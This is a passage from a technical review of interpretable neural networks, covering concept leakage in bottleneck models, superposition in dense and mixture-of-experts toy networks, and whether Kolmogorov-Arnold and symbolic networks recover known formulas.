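| no | no | no | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| no | yes | no | 0.01 | 0.0145 |
| yes | no | no | 0.99 | 0.0145 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.999 | 0.0014 |

Every value rounds to the correct label. The average concept loss is about 0.008 bits, but the unit's values identify the species exactly, which removes the 0.5 bits of task loss. By the measure in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, leakage is 25 percentage points, the gap between 100% accuracy and the 75% that the true concept allows.

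The task loss rewards only part of this code. When the wings aren't red, the beak doesn't affect the answer, so using 0.01 for some of these birds raises the concept loss without improving the answer. A unit that gave 0.001 to all of them would lead to equally accurate answers, with a concept loss of about 0.005 bits.

Giving the concept loss a larger weight λ doesn't reliably remove the incentive. The code in the table no longer lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 63. But the encoder could then replace 0.99 and 0.999 with 0.9999 and 0.99999, and make the same change near 0, which would add a hundredth as much concept loss. For any finite λ, some code still lowers the total loss, provided the head can tell the values apart.

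That condition matters in practice. A linear head that receives probabilities needs a weight of about 1,000 on the unit to predict one class with 99% confidence at 0.99 and the other with 99% confidence at 0.999. If it receives logits, the two values become 4.6 and 6.9, and a weight of 4 is enough. Keeping weights small therefore restricts this kind of leakage much more in a model that passes on probabilities than in one that passes on logits. The encoder could still space the values further apart, but that would raise the concept loss.

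A linear head also needs a single threshold on the unit's value to separate "yes" from "no". Suppose species A were the birds with exactly one of the two properties. To keep the concept accurate, the unit must give every red-winged bird a higher value than every other bird, but each group would contain both "yes" and "no" birds. No single threshold could separate the answers, although a small neural network could do so easily. A linear head therefore limits what a model can do with leaked information, and it is also easier for people to read.

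### Complete lists and hard values

Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept list complete when I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, meaning that the input carries almost no information about the answer beyond what the true concepts carry. This quantity is also the most that leakage can lower the loss when the head can make full use of the concepts. In the example it is 0.5 bits. Adding "long beak" to the list brings it to zero, so training no longer rewards the model for leaking information that the concepts lack.

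Espinosa Zarlenga expects complete concept lists to be rare, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Models with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign that their lists are incomplete. The gap supports this but doesn't prove it, since poorly predicted concepts or too simple a head would also lower accuracy.

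Even with a complete list of concepts, there are two ways training can erode transparency. One arises when the head can't compute the answer from the concepts, as with a linear head in the "exactly one" version of the task. Training then rewards the encoder for computing part of the answer itself.

The other arises when the input leaves a concept uncertain. Suppose a species' wings and tail always match in colour, and a photograph is too faded to show the colour but clear enough to show that they match. Calibrated predictions are 0.5 for "red wing" and 0.5 for "red tail". They are also 0.5 and 0.5 for a photograph in which the two clearly differ but it is unclear which one is red. If the encoder instead outputs 0.51 for both concepts in the first case and 0.49 for both in the second, a flexible head can distinguish the cases and use the difference to predict the species. This shift raises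 the expected concept loss by only about 0.0003 bits per concept.

Hard values prevent most of this leakage. If a unit outputs only 0 or 1 and is always right, it equals the true concept and can carry no other information, so the third premise fails. Almudévar and colleagues describe rounding as an ad hoc information bottleneck for this reason. But a hard unit can still leak by being wrong. Suppose that, in the species A example, the unit computes 0.49 for red-winged birds with short beaks, which rounds to 0. The rounded value then equals the answer. The concept loss rises to about 0.26 bits, which is still less than the 0.5 bits saved, so joint training with equal weights would favour the change if it could adjust the encoder through the rounding step. However, a quarter of the rounded values would be wrong, and measuring concept accuracy would reveal this.

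Independent and sequential training remove the reward altogether, although soft values can still carry extra information by accident.

### Keeping the extra information separate

If the list is incomplete and the model has to be accurate, the missing information has to go somewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga defines a form of leakage that should do little harm, which the paper calls benign. Each concept's representation must split into a component C̄ that people change when they intervene and a residual R that they leave alone. Two conditions follow:

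- The residuals hold what the list lacks: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).
- Whatever a concept contributes to the answer sits in its own C̄, so changing C̄ changes that contribution.

The "red wing" unit in the table fails because overwriting its single number also overwrites the information about the beak. A pair of numbers, one for c and one for u, would pass.

The objective can encourage this separation. Espinosa Zarlenga adds to it the task loss after someone has set every concept to its true value. With the single number, this extra loss stays at 0.5 bits whatever the encoder does, because setting the concept erases the information about the beak. With the pair, it can fall to zero, so training favours storing that information where interventions don't reach it. Under standard assumptions, minimising this loss is provably equivalent to meeting the first condition. There is no such proof for the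 second, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

### Random concepts

In the AND example, one concept takes on extra information. A long list of concepts can pass on nearly all the information in the network, even if none of them is related to the task.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) analyse models built on CLIP, a network that turns images and phrases into lists of d = 512 numbers. A concept's score is the projection of the image's list onto the direction of the concept's phrase, and a linear head predicts the class from the scores. CLIP stays frozen, so training can't alter the concepts. Wang and Paschke prove that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the original 512 dimensions, one can very probably still separate them using the scores of random concepts, once the number of concepts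 reaches some constant multiple of d.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose an image is represented by (x₁, x₂) and the classes differ in x₁. If the phrase "umbrella" points along (1, 1) and "invoice" along (1, −1), their scores are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A linear head that gives each score a weight of ½ outputs x₁, so it classifies perfectly. In general, scoring a d-dimensional image representation along d linearly independent directions only changes its coordinates, and a linear head can undo that change whatever the phrases mean.

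As a remedy, Wang and Paschke replace the single list with a decision tree. Each of its m branching points has its own small set of concepts and chooses between groups of classes, such as animals and vehicles. Branching points cannot use each other's scores, so each needs enough random concepts to solve its own problem, and the total rises to about m times d.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using random phrases from a dictionary. With 64 phrases, the flat model reached 90% accuracy and a tree with four branching points reached 75%. The tree caught up when it had four times as many phrases. Since 64 is an eighth of 512, good accuracy evidently takes far fewer random concepts than the theorem's guarantee requires. Even 75% is high for a model that classifies animals and vehicles using unrelated phrases.

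With 60 concepts, replacing random phrases with relevant ones raised the flat models' accuracy only from 89.2% to about 91%, but raised the tree's from 76.5% to 91.6%. The change helped a flat model more on a harder task, classifying 200 bird species with 400 concepts, where accuracy rose from 52% to 65%.

Rounding the scores to binary values might not help much here, because 64 binary values have 2⁶⁴ possible patterns and telling ten classes apart takes only about 3.3 bits. A rounded value protects purity when it matches a true concept, but nobody can say whether the concept "invoice" applies to a photograph of a frog.

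### Why narrow layers crowd features together

Superposition theory concerns when training puts more features into a layer than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks were trained to compress five feature values into two numbers and restore them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the trained network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

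Shi and colleagues work out the trade-off for a network that has two features to represent but can store only one number. Each feature has value 1 with probability p and is otherwise absent. If the network stores one feature and treats the other as always absent, the average squared error is p. If it stores the difference between them, a ReLU decoder errs only when both are present, and the error is 2p². Storing the difference therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below ½. For p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 instead of 0.1.

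A cleverer arrangement can't remove the overlap. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, counted in both orders, add up to at least

d(d − m)/m.

With five features in two dimensions this is 7.5, and it reaches zero only when there are as many dimensions as features.

The "red wing" unit from the AND example is itself a small case of superposition. The logits of its four values fit the formula

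ℓ = −6.9 + 11.5c + 2.3u,

so one dimension holds two features along the same line. Rarity doesn't keep them apart here, since both are present half the time. The difference in size does. The best linear prediction from this logit explains 96% of the variance in wing colour but only 4% of the variance in beak length, although the logit determines both exactly. The concept loss forces the labelled feature to make the big difference, which is an advantage over an ordinary unit, where no feature has priority.

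Storing features is also easier than reading them. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width that grows roughly with k² to recover every combination of k active features, while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of its input needs a width roughly proportional to k. These guarantees cover the worst case, so a trained network may need less width, but they suggest that a linear head can extract less from a crowded layer than a more complex head could.

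#### Features that occur together

The features in the toy networks were mostly independent, unlike real features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of text. They found that overlap between feature directions can help. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so when the direction for "December" spills over into "Christmas", it usually moves the network's output closer to the correct answer.

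Narrow layers and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, both favour this solution. Keeping d features apart and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that add up to about d, while projecting the features onto the m strongest patterns of co-occurrence requires only m. In a test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, and those with six to ten used opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature got its own direction, with no overlap. Related words formed clusters in a layer of 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

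Concepts such as "black wings" and "black tail" are strongly correlated too. If the result carries over, training could favour overlap between them even when the concept list is complete, which would appear as interconcept leakage. But the networks in these experiments had no labelled units, so this is an extrapolation.

#### Is superposition inevitable?

Barez and colleagues argue that superposition results from permissive architectures, which let training produce networks that represent more features than they have neurons, and that designers can prevent it by enforcing sparsity or by changing the basic units of computation.

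The networks with 12 features and 12 dimensions support this. So does *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), which spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons and finds less interference and better performance. A network can therefore be made wider without adding weights. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) examines adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it. The training reduced superposition when the task was demanding relative to the network's capacity, but on simple tasks the number of features grew instead. Both results fit the idea that superposition depends on how much a network has to represent in the space available.

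But according to the overlap formula, a designer can avoid overlap only by widening the layer or having the network represent fewer features. Nobody knows how many features are useful for predicting text, or therefore how wide a language model's layers would have to be. Even in a wide enough layer, some units could be polysemantic because of their random starting weights. Designers of interpretable mixture-of-experts models assume that many neurons and sparse activity will be enough to prevent polysemanticity, and small trained models allow a direct test of that assumption.

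The same reasoning applies to Backpack language models. The context can adjust only 16 weights for each word, one per sense vector. If a word affects later words in more than 16 ways that need to be adjusted separately, some sense vectors have to combine several effects.

### What the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem guarantees

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have no concept loss, so the argument about missing concepts doesn't apply to them. The appeal of their structure comes partly from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. For any continuous function f of n variables between 0 and 1, there are continuous functions of one variable such that

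f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ),

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n. A function of two variables therefore needs ten inner curves φ, which feed five sums, and five outer curves Φ. Every continuous function, however complicated, has a description made only of curves that people could in principle plot.

Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, quotes a modern version of the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem in which the inner functions are universal, so one can choose them before knowing f. A model of house prices and a model of heart disease could share the same inner curves if they had the same number of inputs. Everything specific to the problem would be in a single outer function, and a reader would learn nothing about house prices or heart disease from plots of the inner curves.

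The curves are also extremely irregular. The proof builds something like an uneven staircase, in which most of the inner sums are flat at almost any point (three of the five when there are two inputs). The functions in the theorem aren't smooth even when f is, and they appear impossible to train. Researchers disputed in 1989 and 1991 whether the theorem was relevant to neural networks. Freedman accepts the objection to the functions but thinks the method of proof may still offer some insight into how networks learn.

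Liu and colleagues avoided the irregular functions by using smooth splines and more layers. This makes the curves readable and trainable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small number of smooth curves can represent a given function.

#### Translating to and from ReLU networks

Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, study versions whose curves consist of straight segments, and show how to convert them exactly into ordinary ReLU networks and back. Take a curve through the origin that has slope 1 up to x = 1, slope 3 up to x = 2 and slope 0 after that. It equals

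x + 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 2).

Each ReLU term switches on at a bend and changes the slope by the right amount. At x = 3 the formula gives 3 + 4 − 3 = 4, which is the height of the flat part. Converting every curve this way turns a Kolmogorov-Arnold network into a ReLU network with one more layer. The result can be very wide. If the original has ten units per layer and five segments per curve, the ReLU network may need 500 neurons per layer, although most of its weights are zero.

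Converting in the other direction is simpler. A neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) becomes a unit that adds the lines 2x₁ and −x₂, followed by ReLU-shaped curves. The network keeps its depth and width and gains only about four parameters per neuron. Schoots and colleagues suggest that people could train a ReLU network and then convert it to make it more interpretable.

Any ReLU network, however entangled, can be rewritten exactly as a piecewise-linear Kolmogorov-Arnold network. This translation alone doesn't seem to make the network easier to understand. If a neuron in the ReLU network responds to a mixture of unrelated features, the corresponding unit responds to the same mixture, and the plots around it show only straight lines and single bends, which give no more information than the original weights. Whether a trained Kolmogorov-Arnold network is readable therefore depends on the sparsity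 penalty, the size of the network, the simplicity of the underlying function, and which set of curves training finds, since different sets can compute the same function.

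## Synthetic tasks: concept leakage and superposition under controlled conditions

With real photographs, nobody knows exactly how accurate a model could be using only the true concepts. If a bird classifier does better than expected, its concept units may be leaking, or the concepts may be more informative than people thought. On a synthetic task, researchers can calculate how accurate a bottleneck without leakage would be and compare the trained model's accuracy with that.

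### Digit parity from two absent concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their concept bottleneck model had to classify digits as odd or even from only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about parity. Half of the remaining images showed odd digits, so a bottleneck without leakage could reach only 50% accuracy.

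The trained model reached 69%. By the measure in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, the leakage was 19 percentage points.

Pressure to lower the task loss can't have caused this, because Mahinpei and colleagues trained the model sequentially. The encoder learned only the two concepts and received no information about parity.

It leaked because the probability a concept unit outputs depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Every image was on the "not a 4" side, but some were closer to the boundary. Suppose the unit gives 0.02 to a typical 9, which looks a bit like a 4, and 0.001 to a typical 0. Both values round to the correct answer, but a head can learn to treat the higher one as a sign of an odd digit. The concept loss is lowest when every value is exactly 0, but these differences add so little to the loss that training leaves them in place.

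To check this explanation, Mahinpei and colleagues found the direction in which the images differ most. An image's position along that direction correlated with the outputs of the "4" unit (−0.72) and the "5" unit (−0.67), and position alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. Both units' outputs therefore roughly encoded a quantity that happened to be useful for the task.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiment with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. They used a nearest-neighbour rule as the head, which finds the three training images with the most similar concept values and predicts from their labels, so the result didn't depend on how well a second network trained. Accuracy was 67% with soft concepts and 50% with rounded ones. They also built a simpler task from points in a plane, none of which had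 the concept. Accuracy on this task was 98% with soft values and 47% with rounded ones, about as good as guessing.

### Random concepts

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts with no meaning at all, unlike the digits 4 and 5, which at least have something in common with other digits. They split the space of possible images with a random flat boundary and defined a concept as lying on one side of it. They again trained the encoder before the head, and the task was to predict the parity of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

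| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Even the hard concepts do better than 50%, because an arbitrary cut usually puts more of some digits on one side than on the other. The soft values add the difference between the columns, which grows from 3 points to 14. A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%, so 100 meaningless soft concepts carry much of the information the task needs. A user can't conclude from 92% accuracy that the concepts are relevant.

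The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. On a task with two input features and three concepts, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained model reached 95.9% when its units output unbounded numbers, and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1.

### A missing concept

In all of these experiments the leakage was accidental. Mahinpei and colleagues used a different task to study joint training, which rewards the encoder for leaking. They drew three independent coordinates at random and defined one concept for each, which was present if the coordinate was positive. The answer was "yes" if at least two concepts were present. The network received seven numbers calculated from the coordinates.

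They then left the third concept off the list. Half the time the two listed concepts agree, which determines the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third, and a guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is therefore 75%, which is what a network trained on their true values achieved. (The paper puts the limit at about 83%, which is too high.) The jointly trained model exceeded 90% whenever the weight on the concept loss was 0.1 or less. With large weights its accuracy fell considerably. In theory some leaky code lowers the total loss at any finite weight, but training evidently didn't find a good one.

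To find the missing information, they measured how well each unit predicted each concept. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a unit gives a higher value to a random example with the concept than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two labelled units scored 0.97 and 0.98 on their own concepts and about 0.75 on the missing one.

Even with all three concepts on the list, each unit scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on the other two, although the concepts were independent. A plausible reason is that the units shifted slightly with the answer. The answer depends on all three concepts, so such a unit would carry some information about each.

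Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept. Its average score on that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that it didn't consistently align with the concept. But an unlabelled unit can learn a concept with the sign reversed, so a score near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The wide spread suggests that the unit did learn the concept in some runs, sometimes in reverse. Either way, the labelled units still scored almost 0.7 on the missing concept, so the extra unit did little to reduce leakage into them.

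### How much depends on unusual data

Models rarely have to classify images in which none of their concepts occur, as they do in the parity task. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) argue that leakage in this task is a problem of unfamiliar data. In their version, they trained the encoder only on 4s and 5s, and a linear classifier then used its two concept values to predict the parity of the other eight digits with about 64% accuracy. When they added a detector that rejects images unlike the training data and gives them a random answer, it rejected about 85% of the images, and accuracy fell to about 51%.

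The same model without the detector leaked as much as an ordinary bottleneck, so the detector only stopped the model from using the concept values on unfamiliar images and did not make them purer. That is a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't help with the three-coordinate task, where the training and test data came from the same source.

Lockhart and colleagues tested a less extreme case by putting the missing digits back. The two concepts then determine the parity of a fifth of the images, and guessing on the rest gives 60% accuracy overall. The rounded concepts reached 60% and the soft ones 64%. Leakage fell from 17 points to about 4, with the same task and the same type of encoder.

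The parity experiments show that leakage can happen without any reward for it, but their numbers are poor predictors of leakage in other models. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding from synthetic data to transfer if the real task shares the mechanism behind it, though the accuracies may be too optimistic. Any soft concept unit shares the mechanism here, because its value varies with distance from a boundary. How much a head gains from that variation depends on the data, the concept list and the head, so researchers have to measure it in trained models. Synthetic data can help test the measuring tools, as in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, where the researchers set the amount of leakage in advance.

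Rounding stops the leak but throws away genuine uncertainty about a concept. Lockhart and colleagues kept some of that uncertainty by running the encoder repeatedly with random units switched off, rounding its output each time and averaging the results. If an image is far from the boundary, every run gives the same answer, and the average is 0 or 1 however far away the image is. Only images near the boundary get values in between. The method kept parity accuracy at 50%. On a task where one of the two answers went with ambiguous concepts, it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 52% for plain rounding. Averaging the soft values instead of the rounded ones brought the leak back.

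### Superposition in toy mixtures of experts

If training always crowded features together, a mixture of experts should have as much superposition as an ordinary (dense) network of the same size. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found less. They extended the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* by adding a router, which reads the list x of feature values and picks k experts. Each chosen expert compresses x to m numbers with a matrix W and restores it with the same matrix transposed:

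x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column Wᵢ is the direction that an expert uses for feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the expert represents the feature and 0 if it ignores it, so the sum of the squared lengths, ‖W‖², roughly counts the features represented. Dividing by m gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. For a mixture, Chaudhari and colleagues average over the experts:

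(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m,

where pₑ measures how often the router uses expert e.

They also give each feature i a superposition score, the sum of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)² over the other features j, where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The score is 0 for a feature orthogonal to all the others, and 1 for a feature that shares its line with one other feature of length 1 and is orthogonal to the rest. The paper calls low-scoring features monosemantic, but the score measures overlap between feature directions, so neurons can be polysemantic even when every feature scores 0. Shi and colleagues add that such geometric statistics don't show how accurately a network can recover a feature or whether the network uses that feature.

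The main comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. The dense network had all 20 dimensions in one layer, while the mixtures divided them among 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, or 20 experts with 1. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The mixtures tended to stop at about one feature per dimension.

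Routing reduces superposition because features that go to different experts cannot interfere with each other. In an example with two features and three one-dimensional experts, the best network used one expert when only the first feature was present, another when only the second was, and the third when both were. Its loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for a network whose router sent everything to a single expert. With enough experts, superposition can disappear. If at most five of 20 features are present at once, a designer can give each set of five its own five-dimensional expert, which takes 15,504 experts.

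However, the dense network reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixtures were easier to read partly because they represented fewer features than the dense network.

The effect of the number of experts is also less certain than the difference from the dense network. Dividing by k is correct if pₑ is the probability that the router picks expert e, because those probabilities add up to k. But the paper also describes pₑ as an average routing weight, and those weights add up to 1. In that case, dividing by k would itself lower the superposition figure for mixtures with more active experts, and k rose from 1 to 2 to 5 as the number of experts increased. The division doesn't affect the four-expert mixture, whose k was 1, and that mixture also had less superposition than the dense network.

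#### The missing phase change

In dense toy networks, a small change in how rare or important a feature is can abruptly change how the network treats it. The network may switch from ignoring the feature to giving it its own dimension or storing it in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues looked for such phase changes in mixtures of experts with two or three features and one active expert. For each combination of rarity and importance, they trained ten networks and kept the best. The dense networks had sharp boundaries between the three treatments. With more experts, the boundaries mostly became gradual, and one expert in each mixture gave the most important feature a cleaner direction.

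They take this as evidence that a mixture isn't just a collection of dense networks. But this comparison kept the number of active dimensions equal, so the mixtures had two or three times as many total dimensions and less need to share them. Unstable training, which Chaudhari and colleagues mention in mixtures, may also have blurred the boundaries. Shi and colleagues point out that phase diagrams show the solutions training reached, which may not be the best ones.

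#### Where the router starts

Which features get a clean direction depends heavily on the router's starting weights. In networks with 20 features and four experts, Chaudhari and colleagues chose the features that would initially activate each expert. When every expert started with a single feature, it ended up with a clean direction for only that feature. When the first expert started with the five most important features, it ended up with clean directions for four of them, and the other experts had none. When all features were equally important, every expert put all of them in superposition, though its starting features overlapped somewhat less.

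A larger test used 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each. Across 100 networks with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no clean feature, 387 had one, and none had more than four. The average was 0.7 clean features per expert, although each expert had room for ten. Starting each expert with its own group of features raised the average only to 1.0. A mixture can therefore have less superposition than a dense network even though most of its features still overlap.

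The clean features did match the routing. With random starting weights, an expert with one clean feature handled about 10% of all inputs but 67% of those that contained only that feature. When experts started with assigned features, the second figure was 100%. Designers can therefore influence what an expert specialises in if they know the features in advance, as these researchers did.

Nobody has such a list for a language model. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that experts in real language models each cover many unrelated, narrow topics. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), single neurons inside experts matched named concepts better than neurons in dense models, in line with the toy result. These findings are compatible because an expert can cover many topics and still use different neurons for each.

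## Recovery tests: whether training finds the known structure behind the data

In a recovery test, researchers generate data from a known formula or mechanism, train an interpretable network on the data, and check whether the network displays that same formula or mechanism. A network can predict perfectly and still fail the test, because it may calculate the right outputs in a different way. Researchers have run these tests mainly on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which display formulas, and on biologically informed networks, whose units are named after genes and pathways.

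### What the user has to supply

Liu and colleagues presented Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in 2024 as "collaborators" that could help scientists discover or rediscover laws, with examples from knot theory and the physics of disordered materials. But even for exp(sin(πx) + y²), the user has to choose the size of the network, identify the function each curve represents and judge whether those identifications are right.

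Choosing the number of layers in a network takes some knowledge of the formula it is supposed to find. The function exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) has a simple solution with three layers of curves, which compute the squares, the sines and the exponential. Liu and colleagues note that a network with two layers may have no smooth solution. Someone who starts with two layers might never find the formula, however well training goes. A scientist with real data doesn't know in advance how many layers the formula needs.

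### From splines to symbols

Software can name the curves automatically. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) uses y = sin(x₁) + x₂² as its running example. After training, the spline on the x₁ connection typically looks like a sine over the range of the data, and the one on the x₂ connection looks like a parabola. The standard procedure then replaces each connection's spline separately with the library function that fits it best after shifting and stretching.

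Their library has 25 functions, and several often fit the same spline almost equally well. For example, 200(1 − cos(0.1x₂)) differs from x₂² by less than 0.001 for x₂ between −1 and 1. A tiny change in the spline can determine which one the procedure chooses, even though at x₂ = 30 the parabola gives 900 and the cosine gives 398. In deeper networks, a poor choice on one connection also changes the inputs to later curves, which the procedure fitted assuming those inputs would stay the same.

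Sovrano and colleagues therefore test each candidate function inside the network. They replace the spline with the candidate, train the whole network for 100 steps, record the loss on held-out data and undo the change. They keep the candidate with the lowest loss and move on to the next connection. With 25 candidates, this takes 2,500 training steps per connection.

They compared the two procedures on ten formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The table gives the average squared error on new data for four of them, with the standard deviation over three random seeds:

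| Formula | Fitting each curve separately | Testing functions inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, μN | 107 ± 143 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Kinetic energy, ½m(u² + v² + w²) | 1,310 ± 2,210 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| Relativistic mass, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²) | 0.061 ± 0.014 | 0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Bohr magneton, qh/(4πm) | 0.0007 ± 0.0001 | 0.0006 ± 0.0004 |

The friction formula is just a product of two inputs, and the networks had two units that could multiply, so they could represent it exactly. For kinetic energy, the standard deviation is so much larger than the average that a single seed must have produced nearly all of the error. A user who trained only one network could have gotten a good result or a very bad one.

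Sovrano and colleagues also varied the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. Testing functions inside the network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, the best method still fitted each curve separately, but the curves were built from bell-shaped bumps instead of splines. The instability therefore comes partly from how the network represents its curves and partly from how the software names them.

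These numbers measure prediction error, not how often the procedure found the true formula. Sovrano and colleagues avoid scoring exact matches because different functions can be indistinguishable over a limited range and one formula can be written in several equivalent ways. Their repair doesn't remove this ambiguity, because replacing the parabola with the cosine would barely change the whole network's loss, and they deliberately gave no preference to simpler functions. Noise makes the problem worse, since random errors of 0.01 in a small dataset can easily hide a difference of 0.001. They did not test heavy noise.

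### Accurate networks with unreadable curves

Sometimes no function in the library fits a learned curve. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) used data from sin(x)/x to train a network that could multiply. The obvious solution is to multiply a sine curve by a 1/x curve. The standard network predicted the data accurately, but its curves resembled neither sin(x) nor 1/x.

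Bagrow and Bongard measure recovery with symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active curves that a short sum of library functions can reproduce. Their stricter standard requires the sum to explain 99.99% of a curve's variance. On sin(x)/x, the standard network scored 0% and their own design, S2KAN, scored 100%.

Each connection in S2KAN has a set of named functions and a spline, and training can switch each of these on or off. A penalty counts the adjustable numbers that remain in use. A sine adds one to the count and a spline adds many more, so training tends to keep the spline only where the named functions aren't enough.

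They also tested both designs on ten standard formulas, with ten seeds for each. For x³ + x² + x, a standard network with a single connection learned a curve that two library terms can reproduce, since the formula equals (x + 1/3)³ + (2/3)x − 1/27. With three middle units and six connections, the standard network still fitted the data almost perfectly, but in the median run two terms could not reproduce any of its curves to the stricter standard. With more connections, training could divide the polynomial into pieces in many ways, and most of those pieces have no simple formula.

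Across the ten formulas, two library terms could reproduce a median of 17% of the curves in standard networks of this size, compared with 100% in S2KAN. But S2KAN met the accuracy target less often over three network sizes, in 23 of 30 cases compared with 29 for the standard design.

A high symbolic fidelity score doesn't mean that the network has found the true formula. Symbolic fidelity is measured on each curve separately, so a network full of simple curves can still produce an unwieldy formula. One set of S2KAN networks, too small to learn 2 sin(x)cos(y), ended up with no active curves and scored 100% by convention. A larger network can express the same function in the form sin(x + y) + sin(x − y), which is correct but looks different from the formula that generated the data.

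The result also depends on the menu of candidate functions. When Bagrow and Bongard left 1/x off the menu, a spline in S2KAN learned it almost exactly in three of five runs, while the splines of the standard network never did.

A simulated food chain shows that readable curves can come with the wrong behaviour. Its three populations change chaotically, so two nearly identical starting points drift apart exponentially, at a rate of 0.0081 per unit of time. With a strong penalty, a median of 93% of S2KAN's curves met the stricter standard with two terms, but the median rate fell to about zero, so the typical network did not reproduce the chaos. With a weaker penalty, the median rate was 0.0066 and the median share of curves meeting the standard was still 89%. The error in predicting the next step was small in both cases, so a user would have to run a long simulation to notice the difference.

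### The same function, two different formulas

*Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) uses no splines. By the end of training, each unit applies one function from a library to a weighted sum of its inputs. Trained on data from x², the network ended up with one unit that passed x on and another that squared it, as intended.

It did less well on sin³(6x), the solution of an equation for a substance that reacts and spreads. Because

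sin³(6x) = ¾ sin(6x) − ¼ sin(18x),

two sine units in a single layer would be enough. Faroughi and colleagues used four layers of six units and switched off the pruning of units, so all 24 remained. When x ranged from −2 to 2, 13 of them ended up with a sine or cosine, and the rest with x, x² or an exponential. When x ranged from −4 to 4, the number of sines and cosines rose to 21. Both networks were accurate, with errors of 0.06% and 0.9%, and both estimated an unknown coefficient in the equation well (0.6994 and 0.6985, when the true value was 0.7).

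Faroughi and colleagues interpret the larger number of sines and cosines as a sign that the network was gradually finding the right structure. But the solution was the same over both ranges, so a network that had found the solution's structure should have produced the same formula for both. A reader could learn from either network that the solution oscillates, but would have trouble seeing that it is a cubed sine.

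None of these studies tests whether the middle units are polysemantic or hold features in superposition. Symbolic fidelity measures only the individual curves, not the units that add them up. A unit that adds the sine of a voltage to the square of a temperature responds to two unrelated features, yet both of its curves would score perfectly. Researchers could test for this directly by training a Kolmogorov-Arnold network on the compression task from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with more features than middle units, and checking whether individual units respond to several features.

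### Units named after pathways

A biologically informed neural network takes its structure from a database of pathways, which are groups of genes that work together in a cell. The inputs are measurements of genes, and each unit in the next layer stands for one pathway. A gene connects to a pathway unit only if the database lists it as a member of that pathway. The pathway units therefore have names before training starts, but the training data usually contain only an outcome, such as how long a patient survived.

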